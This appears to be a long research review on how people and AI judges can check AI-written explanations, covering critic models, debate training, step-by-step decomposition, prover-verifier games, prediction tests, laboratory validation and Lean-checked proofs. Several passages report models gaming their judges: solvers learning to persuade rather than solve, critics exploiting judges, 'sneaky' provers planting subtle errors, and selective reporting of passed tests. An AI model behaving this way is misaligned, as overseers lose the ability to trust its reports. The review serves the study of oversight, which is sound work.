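In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then compared the model with human reviewers. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The model caught many more of the planted bugs, partly because the reviewers made fewer comments and did not always know the libraries the programs used. But critics also report flaws that aren't there, which is partly why judges need to check their claims.

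Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. People who edited the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. They mostly deleted comments and seldom added their own. This way of working suits a judge who can recognise a false objection but might not have thought of the true one.

A programmer can often settle such a dispute by running the code. If a critic claims that step 14 of a physics derivation is wrong, the judge may have no similar test. The judge could then reject a sound argument because of a false objection, or accept a faulty one because its explanation is persuasive.

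### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, but most of these experiments only tested existing models. One result from Khan and colleagues was encouraging for training. When they selected the arguments most likely to persuade, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. Soon afterwards, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that actual training improved judge accuracy on questions about stories.

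Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training on competition-style mathematics, using models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The comparison condition had no critic.

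Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because it was learning to convince the judge rather than solve the problems. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more when nobody has the correct answers, because developers then cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

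Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw critics do this in their own early runs, before they limited critiques to 150 words, and they discuss a concurrent project where it also happened. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

A further experiment shows that convincing a judge of the truth can be hard even for a critic trained with the correct verdicts. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions quite well when the researchers rewarded it for reaching the correct verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge to reach it. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.

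Extra rounds of argument helped more here than in Elasky and colleagues' tests. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, letting the solver reply to the critic kept the judge reliable for longer and improved the solver's accuracy. The extra round did not help with the ordinary judge.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that the judges differed in what they knew. A reader who hasn't seen a story can learn a decisive fact from one quotation, and the software confirms that the quotation is in the text. Carro and colleagues use this difference to explain why Khan and colleagues' AI judges gained so much more than their own. The judges in Khan's study could not know the answers and started near chance, while most of those in Carro's study either already knew the answer or had been instructed to believe something false.

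The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues suggests that debate helps most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. The failure of Elasky and colleagues' smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, is consistent with this finding. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment fit it less well, since they knew far less about the topics than the debaters and still improved. People differ from small language models in more than knowledge, so the two kinds of judge may not be comparable on a single scale of ability.

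The debaters' skill also varied. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the errors in their human debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or quotation. An opponent who overlooks the flaw in an explanation can't help a judge much, which may be why debate between copies of GPT-4 had no advantage in that study.

The studies disagree in large part because they compare debate with different alternatives. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than most current models. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right after consultancy in 84% of sessions in which the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those in which it defended a wrong answer. If those rates held for a consultant that was right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after debate. If they accepted every answer the consultant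 gave, they would be right 90% of the time.

Even so, debate could be the safer choice for a judge who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers. In the same data, when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges agreed 63% of the time, but they chose the wrong answer in only 30% of debates. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off when models chose which answer to defend. AI judges were as likely to believe a lone consultant when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When the model faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

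Like the experiments without an opponent, nearly all of these score the judge on the final answer, which can make criticism look less useful than it would be for checking a derivation. In the 2026 training experiment, after the critic had exposed a false step, the judge still had to work out whether the final answer was right. To reject a first-principles explanation, someone checking it only needs to establish that the disputed step doesn't follow.

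## Experiments on breaking an explanation into small steps

One invalid step is enough to reject a derivation, so a judge might do better to check the steps separately. Decomposition splits an argument into small claims and gives each claim and its premises to a checker. The checker sees little or nothing else, so an eloquent introduction or an impressive conclusion can't affect the verdict.

The faulty proof about the cubic polynomial shows how this could help. In the full proof, the claim that both factors are nonnegative appears between a confidently stated factorisation and a true theorem. A judge who sees only that claim would need to check whether x − 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1, and trying x = 0 shows that it isn't.

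### How errors add up

A judge who is right about nearly every step can still reject most long, sound arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 sound steps, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The chance of no flags is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a single flag is enough for rejection, the judge will reject the argument about 63% of the time.

Checkers also miss errors. If a checker catches a false step 80% of the time, one in five arguments with a single false step will pass, unless a false alarm on another step stops them.

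Extra checkers can reduce these errors, but the result depends on how the judge combines their verdicts. The figures in the table are for checkers whose mistakes are independent.

| Rule for flagging a step | Sound 100-step arguments rejected | Single false steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| One checker objects | 63% | 20% |
| Either of two checkers objects | 87% | 4% |
| At least two of three checkers object | 3% | 10% |

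The last rule looks much better than a single checker, but AI models often make the same mistakes, so all three checkers may miss the same error. In an obfuscated argument, every step looks plausible to every checker.

A judge can also treat a flag as a reason to recheck a step, not as a verdict. At a 1% error rate, a sound argument of 100 steps gets one false flag on average, so the judge would usually have to recheck no more than two steps.

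### People who each saw one step

The research organisation Ought tested decomposition with human participants in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The experiment was part of Ought's work on "factored cognition", the idea that people can solve a large problem by dividing it into pieces that each person can handle without knowing the rest.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

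Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. However, the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates, and the threshold for accepting a claim, after seeing the data. Under another setting they examined, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Simpler arguments, with quotations but no subclaims, did about as well as the full ones, so the experiment doesn't show that adding subclaims helped.

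In eight of those nine false acceptances, judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the subclaims linked the excitement to the politics. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that something was missing.

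Splitting the argument could also remove context that a judge needed. Quotations from a film review about "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support the claim that the film was about high-school activists. Other parts of the review showed that the activists were older and that one had graduated from college.

Ought's own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how well decomposition would work on a derivation, whose premises are usually more explicit than a film critic's opinions. But a derivation can also leave out something it needs, and a checker who sees only what is written may not notice the omission.

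### AI checkers that judge one step at a time

Yeadon and colleagues included a step-by-step condition in their physics experiment. An AI checker saw the problem and the solution up to a given step, and decided whether that step introduced an error. A flag at any step counted against the whole solution.

The checkers did slightly worse than when they read whole solutions. Their balanced accuracy was 0.614, down from 0.637, and they named the first false step in 19.6% of flawed solutions, down from 26.1%. They missed 42.2% of flawed solutions, up from 38.3%. These figures imply that they flagged about 35% of sound solutions in both conditions, so the drop in accuracy came mainly from missed errors.

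False alarm rates still varied widely between models. Working step by step, Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3% of sound solutions and DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82%. If each solution had ten steps, those rates would mean wrongly flagging about 0.3% and 16% of individual steps. Even at Fable 5's per-step rate, a sound 100-step argument would be wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the time.

This condition changed several things at once. Checkers could still read all the earlier steps, so they were not judging each claim in isolation. But they couldn't see the later steps or the final answer, where a contradiction or an implausible result might have alerted them to an earlier mistake.

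### Rewriting a proof as separate modules

The steps of an ordinary proof may be poor units to check, because they often rely on definitions and assumptions from several pages earlier. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, therefore had a language model rewrite each proof before checking it. Their method works as follows:

1. The model divides the proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A module may use another's conclusion, but the modules may not depend on each other in a circle.
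2. The model compares the new version with the original and corrects places where it has changed the argument.
3. A checker reads one module at a time. It sees the statements of the other results that the module uses, assumes they are true, and decides whether the module's argument works.
4. A "calibrator" reviews the objections and decides which are real errors.
5. The researchers repeat the process and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

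One solution to an olympiad problem first showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, and later treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but has numbers of both signs. The rewritten version put the two statements side by side, and the checker caught the error.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs for research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single run of the method found 66% of the errors, while a model that read the original proofs found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. About 77% of the method's objections matched a referee's, almost the same share as for the model that read the original proofs.

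A larger test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later reported errors in them. The modular method again did better than ordinary checking, but it still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. The test used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so stronger models might miss fewer.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using AI-written solutions to competition problems. When the model read the whole rewritten proof at once instead of checking it module by module, it still did better than on the original proof. But when they skipped the rewriting and checked the original steps separately, the checker needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as one reading of the whole proof. Hiding the rest of the solution made the separate checks even worse. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from stating each claim's premises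 explicitly, and small pieces without those premises may be harder to judge than the whole.

Without the calibrator, the method did worse than an ordinary reading. In the competition tests, the calibrator saw the original steps as well as the objections, and regraded the steps itself. This means that one reader again sees the whole argument, and eloquent writing might still influence that reader. The experiments didn't vary how persuasive the proofs were, so they don't measure how well decomposition protects against eloquence.

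The model that rewrites a proof may also repair a flaw without saying so, and the checker would then approve a proof that the original author never gave. Barkallah and colleagues instructed the model not to make repairs and checked for them. But in the main experiments the same model did the rewriting, checking and calibrating, so a false belief it held could survive all three stages.

### Other tests on difficult proofs

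A proof may leave out something that experts take for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test on 21 difficult proofs in which ordinary whole-proof checking caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form. A stricter agent, which checked each step against its stated premises, failed to verify one proof because specialists in the field assume, without saying so, that certain objects are linear. The agent lacked this convention and would not add the missing assumption.

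AI review can also find errors in ordinary research papers without a formal proof checker. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. Human experts confirmed the mistakes. These 11 cases don't show how often the system would miss an error or object to a sound proof.

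Another approach is to test a claim without showing the checker the argument for it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems in which one copy of a model revises a proof until another copy stops objecting. The revisions can remove every problem the grader notices and still leave a fatal flaw. The paper cites an earlier system whose grader gave full marks, in five separate readings, to solutions for 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, although most of the solutions were completely wrong.

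Their remedy is to extract the claims that a proof depends on and give each one to fresh copies of the model as a new problem. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to disprove it. A disproof would show that the original argument fails, however convincing it was. This is closer to an independent check than rereading the argument, though copies of one model may still share a misconception.

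With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system scored 87.6% on 30 olympiad-style problems. It also used repeated solving, grading and revision, so we can't tell from that score how much the isolated claims contributed.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to make its steps easy to check, instead of rewriting its explanation afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions for a verifier trained with roughly a thousandth as much computation.

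Training alternated between the verifier and the prover. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier also learned from these solutions, so tricks that had worked before became less effective.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also reports a test in which 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did with solutions from the model before this training. When the prover trained against the verifier, people judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as those of the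 original model.

Training the prover for checkability improved its accuracy only about half as much as training it only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final scores as 60% with checkability training and 80% with correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues note that this comparison may overstate the loss in accuracy, since they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

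The sneaky prover's errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution multiplied 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age, then multiplied by 5 again and gave the father's age as 75 instead of 45. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But that result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected it.

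Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by separating the two tasks. One model learned to solve problems, and a second learned to turn its solutions into a form that a verifier could check. The second model's accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the first. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

Both methods need training problems with known answers, so they can't be trained directly on unsolved questions. Their use for new explanations depends on whether habits learned on school mathematics carry over to much harder arguments. The rewards depend on the final answer and on what convinces the verifier, and neither guarantees that every step is valid.

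### Insights that no single step contains

One objection to decomposition is that an explanation's main idea may not appear in any of its steps. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers one black square and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it. Each step is easy, and the insight is the decision to consider colour.

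Checkers can still establish that the argument is valid, but a reader who wants to understand why the dominoes don't fit has to see all of it.

The objection is more serious when the framing may be wrong. Suppose a family has two children, at least one of whom is a boy, and someone asks how likely both are to be boys. Three of the four equally likely combinations include a boy, and only one of those three has two boys, so the answer seems to be 1/3. That is correct if someone picked the family at random from all two-child families with at least one boy. If a visitor met one of the two children at random and that child was a boy, the answer is 1/2. A checker could approve every calculation in either argument without knowing which argument fits the situation.

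One reply is to state the framing as a claim that someone can check, such as "this family was picked at random from those with at least one boy". Barkallah and colleagues did something similar in their research-level test by adding a separate check that each proof addressed the assigned problem. But this works only if someone writes the assumption down. Otherwise, the checkers have to notice that something is missing, which Ought's judges often failed to do. Rejecting every proof with an unstated assumption would catch more of these errors, but it would also reject sound proofs that rely on familiar conventions, as the linearity example shows.

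Defenders of factored cognition also argue that a person thinking alone understands a problem by answering a series of smaller questions, so a group might be able to divide that work. Each person would still need enough context to answer their question. One film review in Ought's experiment conveyed a good opinion of the film through a long description of the main character's troubles, although no single sentence showed much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger arguments with more levels to capture such meaning better, but its experiment used at most two.

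## Experiments that test an explanation by what people can do with it

A judge can also test an explanation by what people can do once they have learned it. Someone who understands the colouring argument about dominoes can predict that removing any two squares of the same colour makes the board impossible to cover, even though the explanation mentioned only opposite corners. A judge can try such cases on a small board without following the argument. If an explanation contains an insight, people who learn it should do better on new cases than people who haven't.

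### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people did not have and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

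AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z, and a search explores possible continuations. The researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. They defined a concept as a list of weights, v, for which the score v · z is higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones at every step. If a plan works by avoiding something, the score must be lower instead. Of the lists that met this condition, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

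Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two stages:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the full version's move in less than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
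2. **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would survive both stages.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They never named or described the concepts, so the players learned only from examples and fluent prose could not have persuaded them.

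In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it with a pawn. The detour uses an extra move to lure the pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

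| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published gain for the fourth player is 6%, but the counts give 9 percentage points. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors from zero. This result is encouraging for such a small study, which they call a proof of concept.

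The larger weakness is that no comparison group solved the second set of puzzles without the lesson. With only four puzzles per concept, the second set could well have been a little easier. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for such moves. However, their AI students also improved on unrelated positions after being taught a single concept, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously. A fairer test would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as the AI comparison students did.

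A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the study measured how well the players learned to agree with their teacher. A judge can't conclude from better scores alone that the teacher is right, because an astrologer's pupils could also get better at predicting the astrologer's horoscopes. This is less of a concern in chess, where AlphaZero's moves win games, but the study did not test whether the grandmasters played better afterwards.

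### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

When a language model explains its own answer, researchers can change the question and see whether the explanation helps someone predict the new answer. *Would this change your answer?* describes a case in which Google's model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returned in 26 of 30 attempts. One proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should prevent it, and with the new names Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

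Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. A model might say whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other AI models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

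(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain would be about 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

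Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced between 88% and 95% of the original gain. The researchers emphasise the remaining 5% to 12%, which they take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage in a different test, where a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the same data. In either case, most of the predictive value came from an explanation that could have been written without access to the model's reasoning. A judge therefore can't infer from good predictions that an explanation describes what produced the answer.

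People seem to benefit less from explanations than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised people's accuracy by only two points, a strong AI predictor's by about 15, and a weaker one's by about 30. The comparison is rough because the AI predictors could decline to guess. But on questions that both answered, the AI's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so AI predictors are a poor substitute for human readers.

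The participants' notes suggest why the benefit was small. Participants did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the new question, but they had to guess when the question changed a condition the explanation had not addressed. One person changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a plausible comparison that did not determine the model's next answer.

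How much explanations help also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much more room for improvement when it gave medical suggestions. They suggest that this kind of prediction test suits tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that making explanations more fluent did not necessarily make a model's answers easier to predict.

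Training models to explain themselves has had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from trained models helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Because the predictions were specific, a judge could at least test them.

### AI hypotheses in the laboratory

Predicting a model's answer does not show whether the answer is true. An experiment can test an explanation of the natural world against a result that no author controls. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a laboratory robot originally built for drug discovery. The system generated hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designed experiments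 and interpreted the results with little human help.

How well a hypothesis is written doesn't affect how yeast cells respond, so the measurements are an independent check. But the same system chose the experiments and interpreted the measurements. Someone who accepts the selection and interpretation without review is still relying on the system for much of the conclusion.

An audit of another system, Kosmos from the company Edison Scientific, suggests that interpretation needs the most review. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) gave scientists 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked them to support or refute each one by their own analysis or literature search. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so that evidence could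 not influence their judgments.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Scientific literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The audit also comes from the system's developers, who chose the three reports as representative. Still, the gap matters because explanations usually depend on interpretation. If an explanation needed three correct interpretations, and each independently had a 58% chance of being correct, all three would be correct about a fifth of the time.

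One of the Kosmos runs shows how a sound analysis can lead to an unsupported interpretation. The system received measurements from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled by activating certain neurons, a treatment that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos found that the cooled brains appeared to be recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances almost exactly matched those of a human team whose work was then unpublished. This is good evidence that Kosmos did the analysis correctly, but both analyses used the same mice, so the match adds no new evidence for the biological explanation. Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making more nucleotides from scratch, but Mitchener and colleagues point out that this was impossible with data that showed only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brains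 were producing it.

Laboratory checks of this kind are becoming scarce relative to the ideas that need them. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues published a report from Google and MIT on AI in science. According to DeepTech's summary, *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), the report's message is that AI has made hypotheses easy to produce and experiments the new bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It is not fully independent of the Google and MIT report, because Google DeepMind is part of Google.

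### What a successful prediction leaves open

A successful prediction is strong evidence for an explanation only if it would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong. Suppose a judge thinks an explanation has a 50% chance of being right, and that it makes a prediction certain to succeed if it is. Success raises the judge's estimate to only about 53% if the prediction had a 90% chance of succeeding even with a wrong explanation, but to about 91% if that chance was 10%.

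An AI that chooses its own test can therefore make a weak explanation look well supported, even by accident. Suppose it claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds from 0 to 39, so the AI could offer 40 correct predictions in a row, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A judge who tried a few random numbers below 1,000 would probably find a failure. The lists that GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answers had the same weakness.

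Choosing which results to report can have the same effect. If an AI system proposes 1,000 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, about 50 will pass. Someone who hears only about those 50 will think the system is very good. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but that the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. A judge needs to know how many hypotheses failed as well as which ones passed.

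Even a demanding test may not single out the true explanation. For centuries, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth. Galileo then saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system did not allow. But the same phases were also predicted by Tycho Brahe's system, which was false too. In it, the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. The most useful test is one for which the remaining explanations predict different results, and the judge has to know what those explanations are.

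A true explanation may also be impractical to test. Zitnik contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution often takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Kosmos, for example, produced statistical evidence that high blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. To test that directly, researchers would have to raise the enzyme's level in people and monitor their hearts, possibly for years. Until someone does, a judge can assess only the argument and the existing data.

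## The record of machine-checked AI proofs

A computer can check a proof in pure mathematics without any experiment, whereas a claim about heart muscle may take years to test. In 2026, AI companies published hundreds of mathematical results with proofs in Lean. Most also came with a paper for people to read. The paper and the code can differ, so a judge who hears that a computer has checked an AI's proof needs to know exactly what it checked.

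### What Lean guarantees

A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem's statement and its proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. A judge who trusts the axioms and the kernel can skip the proof but still has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, not comments in the file, the accompanying paper or the company's announcement. It also doesn't mean that anyone understands the result. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026 and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading those lines at one per second without a break would take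 more than six months.

Some results hardly need a proof checker. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that a map built from polynomials never sends two points to the same place if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The counterexample is an explicit map in three variables. Anyone with algebra software can compute its determinant and check that it sends two points to the same place. Others also verified it in Isabelle, another proof checker, within a day.

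### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow that obeys them can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that this can happen when a suitable external force acts on the fluid. A large group of AI agents produced the proof, which OpenAI released as a paper and about 230,000 lines of Lean.

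The Lean code proves the theorem, but this does not establish that the paper's argument is sound. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the code with parts of the argument and found that they did not match.

One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, where the task is to find a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is a given function F. Both functions are periodic in two dimensions. The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest results in the code use m + 5.

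The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies, k. The paper's calculation goes as follows:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a coefficient no larger than about 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Solving for φ can multiply that coefficient by about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|^m, which leaves at most about 1/|k|³.
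4. The number of waves with frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³, or 1/r².
5. Adding 1/r² over all sizes r gives a finite total.

With m + 5 derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so the total is again finite. With only m + 3, the contributions would be about 1/r, so this argument would fail.

The paper's version of the lemma is therefore correct, and stronger than the code's because it assumes less about F. The weaker version was enough for the final theorem, so the mismatch does no harm. But a reader who trusted the paper's version because "the proof is checked in Lean" would be relying on a check that covered only the weaker one.

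The paper and the code differ more in the proof that two solutions must be identical. Both bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region of radius R. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The code's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound can easily replace the other. To prove its bound, the paper cites a known theorem about certain operators, while the code instead uses an easier version of that theorem and an extra inequality.

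Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for both mismatches, and it reported each in about three minutes. But their prompts told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this is little evidence that a model would find such differences unprompted.

OpenAI describes the code as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" its paper. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorem, but less accurate if it means every lemma as well, because it would then include Lemma 8.6.

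### Why the code departs from the text

An AI usually writes a Lean proof by drafting it, running Lean, and revising the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop tests whether the accepted proof follows the original argument. If the original contains an error that matters, a faithful translation will never pass, so the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof. This is why the chatbot that received the faulty polynomial proof returned a correct one.

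A chatbot's Lean proof can also depart from a sound argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave the chatbot a correct proof that tr(A²) is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. Here a matrix is a square table of numbers, and tr adds up the entries on its diagonal. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal, but the chatbot's Lean proof skips that step and shows directly that tr(A²) is the sum of the squares of A's entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), this gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18. The shorter proof may well be better, but when Lean accepts it, the proof they supplied remains untested.

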